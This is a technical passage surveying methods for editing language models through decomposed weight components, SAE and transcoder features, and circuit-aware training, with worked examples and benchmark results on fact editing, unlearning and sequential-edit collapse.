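The first premise behind component-based editing was that separable mechanisms carry a model's knowledge. The evidence is mostly against a strong version of this premise, in which each fact has its own location that an engineer can find and overwrite. The layer that tracing identifies depends on how the prompt is worded and hardly predicts where an edit will succeed, and a model can often still answer a paraphrased question after one set of neurons is removed. A weaker version has better support. Models seem to look facts up at one stage and put them into words at another, and editing the lookup stage gives more durable results, at least for facts about a few dozen athletes in three mid-sized models.

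A fact could still have a separable mechanism spread across many layers and neurons, much as the previous-token mechanism found with VPD is spread across several attention heads. The experiments on facts could easily miss such a mechanism, because nearly all of them choose among whole layers, heads or neurons.

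## Editing through decomposed components

Editing whole layers, heads or neurons may make it impossible to change one fact without affecting related ones. Subcomponents and learned features divide a model more finely, and between 2024 and 2026 several groups tried to edit models through them. Their targets include ordinary facts, hazardous biology, emoticons, German text and two abbreviations in Python code.

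### Ablate, rewrite or rescale

When a weight matrix is applied to a vector *x*, each subcomponent $uv^\top$ adds $(v\cdot x)\,u$ to the output. An engineer can remove that contribution or change its direction or size.

| Operation | What replaces the subcomponent | Change in the output for input *x* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablate it | nothing | $-(v\cdot x)\,u$ |
| Rewrite what it writes | $u'v^\top$ | $(v\cdot x)\,(u'-u)$ |
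| Rescale it by *s* | $s\,uv^\top$ | $(s-1)\,(v\cdot x)\,u$ |

All three changes are proportional to $v\cdot x$. The matrix's output is unchanged for inputs with no component along the read direction, so the edit can be no more specific than that direction. Rescaling is the most restricted operation if training may adjust only *s*. It can strengthen a subcomponent, weaken it, switch it off (*s* = 0) or reverse it (*s* below 0), but it can't teach the model anything new.

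Features from an SAE or transcoder allow similar operations on activations. An engineer can set a feature to zero, fix it at some other value, or change the direction it adds. But the feature has no weights of its own in the model, so the engineer normally has to make these changes while the model is running.

Ablation also has a side effect that the table leaves out. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) point out that the later layers still run after a component is zeroed, but on activations that differ systematically from the ones they normally receive, so zeroing doesn't take the component out of the computation. Their editor for image classifiers uses this effect. It zeroes tens of thousands of random sets of components, fits a linear regression to estimate how much each component matters to a given output, and uses these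 scores to choose which components to zero permanently, for example to correct an error or make the classifier forget a class.

### The emoticon edit

Bushnaq and colleagues edited their 67-million-parameter model by hand so that it would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o". The edit has to use what the model has computed about the context. Changing how the model treats the colon wouldn't work, because colons also introduce lists and appear throughout computer code.

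VPD had found six subcomponents, all in the second MLP matrix of the third layer, that are active on the first character of an emoticon. They are barely active anywhere else, even on the same characters in other contexts. The researchers chose one of the six and replaced its write direction with the direction for the token "o" in the unembedding. If $\hat u_o$ is that direction scaled to length 1, the edited matrix is

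$$W' = W - (u + \alpha\,\hat u_o)\,v^\top$$

This edit replaces the old piece $uv^\top$ with $-\alpha\,\hat u_o v^\top$, where α sets the strength. The minus sign is needed because $v\cdot x$ is negative on emoticons for this subcomponent. If $v\cdot x$ is −2 at a colon that opens an emoticon and α is 3, the new piece adds $6\,\hat u_o$ to the residual stream, which raises the score of "o".

They measured off-target effects as the KL divergence between the original and edited models on two sets of tokens. The first set is the 20 tokens before and after each token where the subcomponent is important, since that text is most likely to share computation with the emoticon. The second is all tokens where the subcomponent is unimportant, in a sample of the whole dataset.

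For comparison, they used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common and cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves *W* frozen and trains a small addition to it,

$$W' = W + BA$$

where *B* has only a few columns and *A* only a few rows. With one column and one row, the addition has the same form as the hand edit, except that training picks both directions. The researchers trained LoRAs on the same matrix to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon, with a penalty for changing predictions on the 20 tokens either side.

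| Training passages for the LoRA | Surrounding text | Rest of the dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | LoRA did better than the hand edit | hand edit did better |
| 947 | LoRA did better | LoRA did better |

Ordinary fine-tuning beat the edit outright once it had about a thousand examples, and even ten were enough on the kind of text it had trained on. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the example as cherry-picked, since they chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that dealt with nothing else. They also say that this was the first editing technique they tried. They suggest that the edit might do less damage if its write direction were chosen to avoid disturbing the one layer between the edit and the output, which reacts to the altered residual stream. They also suggest a LoRA that may only read from, or write to, the directions of chosen subcomponents.

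The comparison also depended on VPD for both the LoRAs' training data and the measure of success. The researchers used the subcomponent to find the training passages, and they counted an edit as successful if "o" became likely on the tokens where that subcomponent is active. The hand edit would therefore not have been penalised for missing an emoticon that only the other five subcomponents respond to. Someone without a decomposition would have had to collect training passages some other way, which is easy for emoticons but could be very hard for a behaviour such as deception.

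### Decomposing only what the edit needs

The emoticon edit required first decomposing the whole model with VPD, although most of the model has nothing to do with emoticons. The compute this takes grows quickly. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) reports that VPD-style decompositions of larger models are uninterpretable and poor for editing. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) look only for the subcomponents that process a chosen set of inputs, the target data.

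The simplest way to do this would be to run the usual method on the target data and nothing else. It finds pieces that reproduce the model's output on that data, but the pieces can do anything at all on other inputs. The two-by-two matrix used earlier to illustrate subcomponents shows why:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The vector (1, 1) stands for text about Paris and (1, −1) for closing a bracket. Suppose the target data contains only Paris. Two candidate pieces are

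$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad D=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

*A* and *D* both turn (1, 1) into (2, 0), as *W* does, so the target data gives no reason to prefer either. But *A* contributes nothing for the bracket, while *D* contributes (2, 0). An engineer who removed *D* to erase Paris would also change the output for the bracket from (2, 4) to (0, 4).

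Targeted decomposition therefore trains on ordinary text as well, and turns VPD's remainder Δ into a catch-all component. VPD keeps the remainder small and does without it on every input, but here it can hold most of the model. Training treats the two kinds of text differently:

- On target text, an adversary may scale the catch-all by anything from 0 to 1, along with the unimportant subcomponents. The important subcomponents therefore have to reproduce the model's predictions by themselves.
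- On other text, the catch-all stays fully on. A subcomponent may still take part, but training charges for every subcomponent that the model needs there.

With *A*, the catch-all is $W - A$, which gives the right output for the bracket on its own. With *D*, the catch-all gives the wrong output, (0, 4), so the model needs *D* on bracket text too. Training penalises this extra use, so it favours *A*. The same penalty pushes any mechanism that the model never uses on the target data into the catch-all, where it doesn't have to be decomposed.

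On a toy network with 100 known mechanisms, the method found exactly the three that the target inputs used, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500. Vigouroux and Sharkey then applied it to the four-layer model that VPD had decomposed, using two prompts as the target, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". These lines load two popular Python libraries, and programmers nearly always continue them with "np" and "pd". Runs from two random starting points gave similar subcomponents. The decomposition for both prompts had 77 subcomponents, and 69 of them closely matched subcomponents from separate runs on each prompt.

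The full decomposition, however, uses 1,708 subcomponents on the same two prompts. The difference arises partly because subcomponents that are always active together in fixed proportion on the target data can merge into one. Merging simplifies the description of the prompts, but a merged subcomponent may combine mechanisms that the model uses separately on other text. Someone who wants to edit only one of these mechanisms therefore has to choose target data on which the model uses them separately.

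A broader target was CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. The method matched the accuracy of the full decomposition with about 7% of the compute, and found 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 for the whole model. A model made only of those 1,638 had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language the researchers tried. On English text it mostly predicted "the". The divergence on CSS is still large. If only two tokens were possible and the original model gave "France" a 90% probability, a divergence of 0.6 would correspond to a drop to about 38%.

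Removing CSS from the model was harder than extracting it, because many of the 1,638 subcomponents are also used for other tasks. The researchers searched for subcomponents that are often active on CSS and rarely on general text. Some had narrow roles, such as one that handles indentation in CSS but is inactive on indentation in Python. Ablating these subcomponents individually made the model's predictions worse on CSS and left its predictions on other languages unchanged. This did not delete the model's ability to write CSS, but it identified subcomponents that an engineer could start with.

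### Erasing and swapping two completions

Vigouroux and Sharkey made their most precise edits on a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, again using the numpy and pandas prompts. They found 248 subcomponents, about five per matrix. Some mattered only for "np", some only for "pd", and the rest for both, including a few that are active at the start of every line.

Ablating the subcomponents specific to one prompt stopped the model from completing that prompt, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. In the two-token example, a divergence of 0.01 is roughly the effect of lowering the probability of "France" from 90% to 85%. When the researchers instead decomposed the model using only the two prompts, removing any subcomponent caused heavy damage on other text, as the *D* example would suggest.

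They then tried to rewire the model. If one subcomponent reads "numpy" and writes towards "np" while another reads "pandas" and writes towards "pd", swapping their write directions should swap the answers. They did this for two pairs in the tenth layer (block 9, counting from zero), one in attention and one in the MLP, and rescaled the write directions because the two members of a pair aren't equally active on their prompts. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in the middle of real code.

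The swap is better evidence than the erasure that the subcomponents correspond to real mechanisms. Training rewarded subcomponents that the model can do without on unrelated text, so a clean erasure is close to what the method optimises for, but it did not reward subcomponents whose outputs can be swapped. The researchers tried only two pairs, chosen beforehand as promising, and both contributed to the success of a single edited model. Off-target changes were also a little larger than for the erasure, with a KL divergence below 0.1 on most tokens. But the model still predicted "np" and "pd" in unrelated contexts, so the edit was more selective than exchanging the two words everywhere.

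Vigouroux and Sharkey call this an easy target because the strings are short, memorised and tied to particular tokens. They expect editing knowledge about the world to take more work, both in choosing the target data and in designing the edit. Their larger model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards.

The researchers also worry about redundancy. If a model has two mechanisms that each supply the same answer, the decomposition needs only one of them to reproduce the output, and the other goes into the catch-all. An engineer could then ablate everything the decomposition found and still leave a working copy in the model. To look for hidden copies, the researchers compared the effect of removing a subcomponent from the full model with the effect of removing it when only the active subcomponents were running. If the removal barely changes the full model's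 output but makes the reduced model fail, something in the rest of the full model was compensating.

In a toy network trained to do the same copying task in two attention layers, the decomposition missed many of the redundant pieces. The numpy and pandas decomposition seemed complete, while the CSS one showed signs of missing some pieces. The test for completeness covers only a small fraction of subcomponents, so even the numpy and pandas result is tentative. Redundancy could be the main obstacle to editing the Paris fact, because a model might recall it through the Seine, the French language and much else.

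### Retraining a single number

An engineer who chooses a new write direction by hand must know what the later layers will do with it. Training only the scale and leaving both directions fixed avoids that problem. One of VPD's developers tried this in a short exploratory study on the same 67-million-parameter model and decomposition. The aim was to raise the model's loss on German to about 10.83, the loss from uniform guessing, while raising its loss on English by less than 0.1.

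The study began with the 16 subcomponents that looked most specific to German and trained one scaling factor for each. With very little German training text, this method did less harm to English than a rank-one LoRA on every matrix, which has about 55,000 trainable parameters. With more text, the LoRA matched and then outperformed it.

Most of the 16 had automatically generated labels about foreign languages in general, and only one label mentioned German alone. Training only that subcomponent's scale worked better than training all 16. The best solution made the scale negative, so the subcomponent pushed in the opposite direction whenever German appeared. Training this one scale took about four German tokens to reach the goal, compared with 32 for LoRAs of rank one or four. However, the count of four leaves out the German text already used to train the decomposition and the work of labelling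 its subcomponents.

The training penalty for collateral damage mistakenly covered only English instead of everything except German, so the LoRAs and the 16-scale version often ruined French, Spanish and Italian as well. The single-scale edit left French and Spanish nearly intact. A LoRA confined to the same matrix did not, so the protection came from the subcomponent's own directions and not merely from editing a smaller part of the model.

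But the single-scale edit still damaged Italian. A closer look at the text that activates the subcomponent suggested that it responds to Italian too, and that the label was wrong. This is a real example of the "French cities" problem. The label was accurate enough to improve the edit, but it gave no sign of the side effect, which only a test on Italian text revealed.

### A weight component for a chosen topic

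Another way around the cost of decomposition is to compute a component for one topic directly. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, collect the vectors that reach a matrix on text about the topic and on reference text, and write $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ for the sums of $xx^\top$ over each. The part of the matrix that belongs to the topic is then

$$W^+ = W\,\Sigma^+\,(\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-)^{\dagger}$$

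where † denotes the pseudoinverse, which acts as an ordinary inverse when one exists. Subtracting $W^+$, or some fraction of it, should make the model forget the topic. With the two-by-two matrix, one Paris vector (1, 1) and one bracket vector (1, −1), the sum $\Sigma^+ + \Sigma^-$ is twice the identity matrix, and the formula gives

$$W^+ = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\2&-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

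which is *A*, without any training. The separation is perfect here because the two inputs don't overlap. Where topic and reference text use the same directions, the formula divides each direction according to how heavily each kind of text uses it, so some of the topic stays and some of the rest goes.

Kwon and colleagues tested this method on Llama-3.2-1B with TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors that a model first learns and then has to forget. Verbatim recall fell from 1 to 0.028, compared with 0.095 for the best method that uses repeated training. The trained methods did better on privacy, where a model that never saw the data scores 1. The best of them reached 0.95, while Kwon and colleagues' method reached 0.65. Their method took about two minutes per topic instead of tens of minutes. The model is more than ten times as large as the ones in the VPD studies, but $W^+$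 need not correspond to any one mechanism, because it includes whatever the matrix does with the directions that the topic's text uses.

### Sparse autoencoders for forgetting a subject

SAEs already exist for models with billions of parameters, so researchers could try them on harder edits sooner. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. They tested the models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that indirectly measures knowledge useful in making weapons of mass destruction. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only questions that the original model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options.

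One feature was active on text about natural selection and adaptation. The researchers tested it on a related question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. When they set the feature to zero, the model still gave the right answer a probability above 99%. When they forced it to about −20 wherever it was active, the model gave a wrong answer with the same confidence. Without intervention, the feature can exceed 10 on this kind of text but is never negative, so the edit pushed the model into a state it wouldn't normally reach. If the model had depended on the feature for its answer, setting the feature to zero should have been enough to change that answer.

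A control experiment tested whether the feature's direction mattered by keeping the original features as triggers but injecting random directions. This worked much worse than the original directions in Gemma-2-2B, but just as well in the older Gemma-2B. The second result suggests that the feature in Gemma-2B served mainly to detect biology, and that almost any large disturbance would have spoiled the answer.

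With 10 to 20 features, the edits removed a large share of the hazardous answers. Compared with RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes the weights to scramble a model's activations on hazardous text, they did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated multiple-choice questions but less to its predictions on ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the SAEs or the intervention method would have to improve a lot to compete with fine-tuning.

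In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) made the intervention conditional on the prompt. Their method measures the share of tokens in the prompt on which any of the selected features is active, and forces the features negative only if that share exceeds the level that 5% of ordinary Wikipedia passages exceed. A passing mention of a virus therefore no longer triggers it. On Gemma-2-2B, the method reduced accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 100%, a starting level that results from the same selection of questions, to 29.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. RMU reduced it to 50.0% and the earlier SAE method to 59.2%. All three kept about 99% on unrelated questions. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also argues for conditional clamping, and Zhou, Patil and colleagues, in *LLM Neurosurgeon*, used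 SAEs to remove topics in the larger Gemma 2-9B.

These results overturn the claim that SAEs aren't competitive on this benchmark, but the improvement came from better choosing when to intervene. The method works somewhat like a topic filter inside the model. The knowledge is still in the weights, and anyone who can download them can run the model without the filter.

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) makes the change in the model's weights. It selects features that are much more active on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field, then trains a LoRA to reduce their activation on the hazardous text. Additional loss terms keep the model's activations close to their original values on the harmless text and on a few sentences written to preserve fluency. The table compares its biology results on Llama-3.1-8B with those of two other fine-tuning methods, RMU and ELM.

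| Model | Hazardous questions (lower is better) | Ordinary biology questions | Fluency on related topics, 0 to 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 0.56 |
| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 0.77 |

CRISP removed slightly more of the target knowledge than RMU and preserved much more of the neighbouring biology, although the edited model's text was still clearly less fluent than the original's. Results on cybersecurity were closer, and RMU preserved slightly more ordinary computer science. CRISP edits the model by ordinary fine-tuning, using SAE features to identify what to suppress, so the training doesn't have to disrupt everything the model computes about viruses. This may be the most practical use of components at present, because a feature can be a useful training target without being an exact piece of the model's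 mechanism.

### SCAN: facts through transcoder features

The edits described so far erase or swap things. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, replace facts one after another, as ROME and AlphaEdit do, using ready-made transcoders for Gemma2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. For a fact such as Paris being in France, the editor works as follows:

1. It runs the prompt and records which transcoder features are active in every layer.
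2. It estimates how much each feature influences the others and the answer "France", and discards the weak links. What remains is a circuit for the old answer.
3. From the circuit, it keeps the features that are active on the last token of the subject, "Paris".
4. It trains new output directions for those features until the model answers "Italy", and stores them.

Later, when a prompt arrives, the program finds the features in that prompt's circuit and compares them with the stored set. If $V_A$ is the stored set and $V_B$ the new one, their overlap is

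$$J = \frac{|V_A \cap V_B|}{|V_A \cup V_B|}$$

If *J*, the fraction of all distinct features that the stored set and the new prompt share, exceeds 0.25, the program adds the difference between the new and old outputs to the residual stream, leaving the model's weights unchanged. With 40 stored features, 30 features in the new prompt and 20 in common, *J* is 20/50, or 0.4, so the program applies the edit.

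The restriction to the subject's last token addresses a problem with any edit made through shared features. Prompts about the native languages of the mathematician Thomas Joannes Stieltjes and the political scientist Arend Lijphart both activated a layer 19 feature that promotes "Spanish", "English" and "Arabic". This feature represents languages in general, so rewriting it to change one person's language could also change other people's.

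Liu and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence on three datasets and compared SCAN with six other editors. RECT limits how far weights move relative to their original values. GRACE and MELO, like SCAN, leave the original weights unchanged and store their edits separately. These are the results for CounterFact on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The last column gives the share of prompts about other subjects whose top answer stayed the same.

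| Editor | Edits | Paraphrases | Neighbours unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 37.2% | 12.6% | 2.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| RECT | 10.4% | 8.1% | 0.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.7% | 39.6% | 45.9% |
| GRACE | 100% | 1.0% | 99.8% |
| MELO | 90.1% | 59.7% | 48.1% |
| SCAN | 100% | 86.7% | 95.1% |

SCAN was the only editor to do well in all three columns. Models edited with SCAN also kept their scores on general tests such as school-level mathematics after 3,000 edits, while the scores of models edited with RECT or MEMIT fell towards zero after 2,000. However, the baselines look unusually weak. MEMIT's success rate was zero here but 65.7% after 2,000 edits in Fang and colleagues' tests on a similar Llama model, so the settings must account for some of the gap.

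Much of SCAN's precision seems to come from the trigger. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, the subject's features correctly matched 99.2% of paraphrases to their edits and rejected 93.1% of neighbouring prompts. SCAN's scores for that model were almost the same, at 98.3% and 93.0%. GRACE's trigger is too narrow, so it protects the neighbours but misses nearly every paraphrase, as the table shows. The trigger also helps explain SCAN's stable results on general tests, because a model with unchanged weights behaves normally whenever no edit applies.

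Transcoder features appear to identify which fact a prompt is about quite well. However, CounterFact's neighbours are different subjects, so these results provide little evidence about whether the features can distinguish between facts about the same subject. A question about the river in Paris also contains "Paris" and may share enough features to trigger the edit about the country. The program also has to trace a circuit for every prompt before it can determine whether to apply the edit, which takes much more computation than a text search for the relevant fact.

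### How much this adds to fine-tuning

Only the emoticon and German studies compared an edit of decomposed weights with a LoRA trained for the same purpose, and the decomposition helped when examples were scarce. Collecting a thousand passages with emoticons takes far less work than decomposing a model, so saving those examples isn't worth much in itself. Decomposing the model is easier to justify if one decomposition serves many edits, if nobody can supply the examples, or if an engineer needs some idea of what else an edit will do. The labels in the German study, which a LoRA's trained matrices lack, helped with this last need by showing why the first version of the edit was harming other languages and pointing to a better one.

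SCAN comes closest to updating facts about the real world. One of its datasets, WikiFactDiff, consists of changes to Wikidata between 2021 and 2023, and on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct SCAN succeeded on all the edits and 87.5% of the paraphrases. But SCAN corrects the model as it runs and leaves the model itself unchanged, and 8 billion parameters is small for 2026. CRISP changes the weights of a model that size, but it suppresses a subject rather than replacing one fact with another. The edits to decomposed weights have the most exact effects, and they have changed an emoticon, a language and two abbreviations in models with at most a tenth as many parameters as GPT-2 XL.

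Using such components to make a model place Paris in Italy would be a much harder test than swapping "np" and "pd". The completion "np" follows one fixed phrase, but questions about Paris take many forms, and the target data would need enough of them to cover every way the model produces "France". If the data contained only "Paris is a city in the country of", the decomposition could merge the model's knowledge of Paris with its handling of that sentence, and the edit might fail on a paraphrase. Comparing such edits with ROME and AlphaEdit on CounterFact would show whether they remain precise on facts like this, but none of the studies of decomposed weights did so.

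## How far an edit reaches and what else it changes

A precise edit changes everything that follows from the new fact and nothing else. Edits that update all of these consequences tend to change unrelated answers too, while narrower edits tend to leave the old consequences in place. Most of the scores so far cover only the edited sentence, its paraphrases and facts about other subjects, so they don't measure most of what an edit should change.

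### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Suppose an engineer edits a model so that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

| Question | Answer after the edit |
| --- | --- |
| **Should change** | |
| Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? | Italy |
| Which city is the "Iron Lady" in? (a nickname for the tower) | Rome |
| Which city has the most famous tower built by Gustave Eiffel's company? | Rome |
| Which famous iron tower stands in Rome? | the Eiffel Tower |
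| **Should stay the same** | |
| How tall is the Eiffel Tower? | about 330 metres |
| Which city is the Louvre in? | Paris |
| Which currency do visitors to the tower need? | the euro |
| **Unclear** | |
| Which river is nearest to the tower? | the Tiber, if it stands in the centre of Rome |
| Which city hosted the 1889 World's Fair, for which the tower was built? | Paris or Rome |
| Which monument is the symbol of Paris? | the Eiffel Tower, or something else |

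The unclear questions have no right answer until someone decides what the edit means. If it means that workers moved the tower to Rome last year, Paris still hosted the fair, but if it means that the tower has always stood in Rome, perhaps Rome hosted it. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, where an edit changes the NBA's most valuable player of 1998 from Michael Jordan to Reggie Miller. The edit doesn't determine whether Miller played for Jordan's team or that team never reached the finals.

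### Tests of consequences

RippleEdits, a benchmark used in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), has six criteria. Four cover answers that should change: other names for the subject, logical implications of the new fact, and two kinds of combination with other facts. The other two cover answers that should stay the same, such as the tower's height. The scores count only edits that took effect, which ranged from 18 to 99 out of 100 across the study's conditions. An editor that fails on the harder facts can therefore still score well.

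Ren and colleagues use "portability" for a model's ability to apply an edited fact to aliases, reversed relations and further reasoning. Sequential AlphaEdit edits succeeded about 70% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the edited model got only 8.6% of the portability questions right.

MQuAKE, another benchmark, has multi-hop questions, which chain two to four facts. In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on these questions with its accuracy when they asked for each step separately.

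| Method | Separate steps | Multi-hop questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 86.8% | 17.6% |
| MEMIT | 76.3% | 11.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1% | 10.1% |
| LoRA trained on the plain facts | 66.0% | 27.6% |
| CaKE | 90.6% | 57.3% |

If errors on each step were independent, ROME's 86.8% would give about 75% on two-step questions and 57% on four-step ones. The actual score is far lower, so most errors come from failing to combine facts that the model can state individually.

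### Why the new fact doesn't reach the answer

Yao and colleagues traced how models complete "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is". In LLaMA3-8B, which has 32 layers, the process has three stages on questions that the model answers correctly:

1. At the end of "the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of", the country becomes detectable at layer 6 on average.
2. The country and the request for a capital reach the last token of the prompt at about layers 13 and 14.
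3. The capital becomes detectable there at about layer 19.

To test this account, the researchers replaced the representation of the country at the last token with that of another country. The answer changed to match in 85% of cases, and in 97% for Qwen2.5-7B. Swapping the requested relation worked in only about 56% of cases, so the evidence for that part of the account is weaker.

These stages explain why an edit can work on a direct question and fail on a chained one. MEMIT and AlphaEdit usually change layers 4 to 8 of this model. When a prompt names the Eiffel Tower, the tower's key reaches those layers and triggers the edit. But when a prompt asks for the city with the most famous tower built by Gustave Eiffel's company, the model first has to identify the tower. It may not do so until after layer 8, and later layers can still supply Paris. WISE has the opposite problem because it changes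 late layers. If the edited fact is the first step of the chain, the early layers have already retrieved the old answer before the edit can act.

Unedited models fail in similar ways. On one group of questions, LLaMA3-8B could recall both facts needed for the answer but never combined them. The intermediate answer was detectable at the last token in only 17.7% of these cases. When it was detectable, it appeared at layer 21 on average, which left few layers for the second step. Some failures that researchers attribute to editing are therefore limits of the original model.

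These tests also require the model to answer immediately, without reasoning in writing first. A model that first writes "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" can read the city from its own text, which makes the second step as easy as a direct question. Current models often reason in writing, so this should help them, but only if the edit holds during the reasoning. Ren and colleagues found that some edited reasoning models drifted back to the old fact.

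### Training the route as well as the fact

CaKE (circuit-aware knowledge editing) addresses this problem by changing the training data. A language model writes plain statements of the new fact, along with puzzles that require the model being edited to use the fact at different stages of a computation. In one puzzle about the tower, three landmarks might have different colours, and the model has to name the city of the green one, so it must work out which landmark is meant before it looks up the city. In another, a book might cover Rome on page 6 and Paris on page 72, and the model has to name the page that covers the tower's city. CaKE uses its analysis of circuits, the connected sets of components behind a behaviour, to design the puzzles but not to restrict which weights may change, and it trains a LoRA on every layer.

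CaKE's gain was large on small models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 61.4% of the multi-hop questions correctly with CaKE, compared with 25.7% with the next-best editor. The gain was smaller on LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, which reached 65.4% with CaKE and 53.2% with ordinary LoRA training on the facts. After editing, the 8-billion-parameter model scored within about a point of the original on general tests.

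In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) limit which weights the edit changes. Their method, MCircKE, compares the model's answers to a multi-hop prompt and a second prompt with a different subject. It uses gradients to estimate how much each connection between attention heads and MLP layers contributes to the difference, keeps the few thousand strongest connections, and trains a LoRA only on the modules they join. The table gives accuracy on multi-hop questions.

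| Model | ROME | CaKE | MCircKE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Large | 15.0% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 12.5% | 40.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-J | 23.2% | 56.3% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0% | 35.4% | 46.2% |

The best evidence that the choice of modules matters comes from a test on 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large. Accuracy on multi-hop questions was 67.7% after training within the traced circuit, 39.3% after training the whole model, and 26.0% after training only the MLP layers. Training only the MLP layers still gave 58.9% on direct questions, so the model had learned many of the facts but could not chain them together. Training a random set of connections gave 15.1% on multi-hop questions, but it also did badly on direct questions, so this result is weak evidence about which connections the model needs for chaining facts.

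MCircKE traces the circuit on a prompt that chains the edited fact to a further one, so it uses information about which consequence matters before it makes the edit. An engineer might not have that information in practice. The baseline scores also vary a great deal between studies. On one version of MQuAKE, Yao and colleagues report 8.8% for ROME and 63.1% for CaKE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while Zhao and colleagues report 39.0% for ROME and 35.4% for CaKE on Qwen2.5-7B. Because the ranking reverses, these results can't support firm conclusions about which method is better.

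Zhao and colleagues tested only single edits. The circuits for different facts overlapped far more than random sets of the same size would, so engineers might be able to reuse a circuit instead of tracing a new one for each edit. But because of this overlap, a long series of edits would keep changing the same modules.

### Damage from accumulated edits

Repeatedly editing the same few matrices eventually damages the model's general ability. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that most editing methods could make only a few dozen edits before general test scores fell. After 10,000 sequential edits with ROME, MEMIT or a related method, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

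Part of the cause is that edits accumulate. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of handling a stream of edits. A matrix with a single entry shows the difference. Suppose the original knowledge and every edit use a key of 1, and every edit requests a change of 1 in the output. If each edit balances its request only against the original knowledge, as in MEMIT, it adds 1/2 to the weight. If edit number *t* also protects the earlier edits, as in AlphaEdit, it adds 1/(*t* + 1). Solving for all *t* edits together gives a total change of *t*/(*t* + 1).

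| Number of edits | Ignoring earlier edits | Protecting earlier edits | Solving for all edits together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.0 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 6.5 | 0.999 |

Liu and colleagues prove that worst-case bounds for full matrices follow the same pattern of linear growth, logarithmic growth and a constant limit. Real growth can be slower, because edits that change the weights in different directions partly cancel. Their editor applies edits one at a time but reaches the same solution as solving for all the edits jointly, by keeping running totals and measuring each requested change against the original weights. This equivalence is exact for a single layer but can fail when edits to one layer alter the keys of the next.

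On Qwen3-8B, this editor still succeeded on 91.3% of CounterFact edits after 10,000 of them. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was 72.5% after 1,000 edits and 70.5% after 10,000, so the model's general performance did not collapse. But the edits were imprecise. The model kept its original answer on only 11.3% of the unrelated prompts after 1,000 edits, and on 8.8% after 10,000.

In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the singular value decomposition to examine which parts of a matrix the edits damage. Like VPD, this method writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, but it orders the pieces by size and makes their directions perpendicular, without regard to what they do. In Llama 3 8B, the largest pieces, which made up 5% of the total size, were enough to recover about 63% of the model's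 performance on language tests. Random changes to the largest pieces did sharp damage, while equally large changes to the smallest did almost none. Over the course of 2,000 MEMIT edits, the largest pieces gradually rotated away from their original directions, and the model collapsed.

Zhang and colleagues therefore remove the parts of each update that read from or write to those dominant directions. After 10,000 edits, this raised MEMIT's success on CounterFact from 62.3% to 95.6% and its score on neighbouring facts from 48.1% to 62.2%. The unedited model scored 89.7% on neighbouring facts, so this protection, too, helps general ability more than precision.

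Standard editing tests can miss a model's collapse. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits with five combinations of model and method. Three of the edited models, including Qwen2.5-7B after AlphaEdit, fell to roughly chance on MMLU, yet every edit still succeeded and the neighbouring facts looked normal. Anand estimated the key statistics from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have contributed to the AlphaEdit and MEMIT failures.

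### Shattered representations

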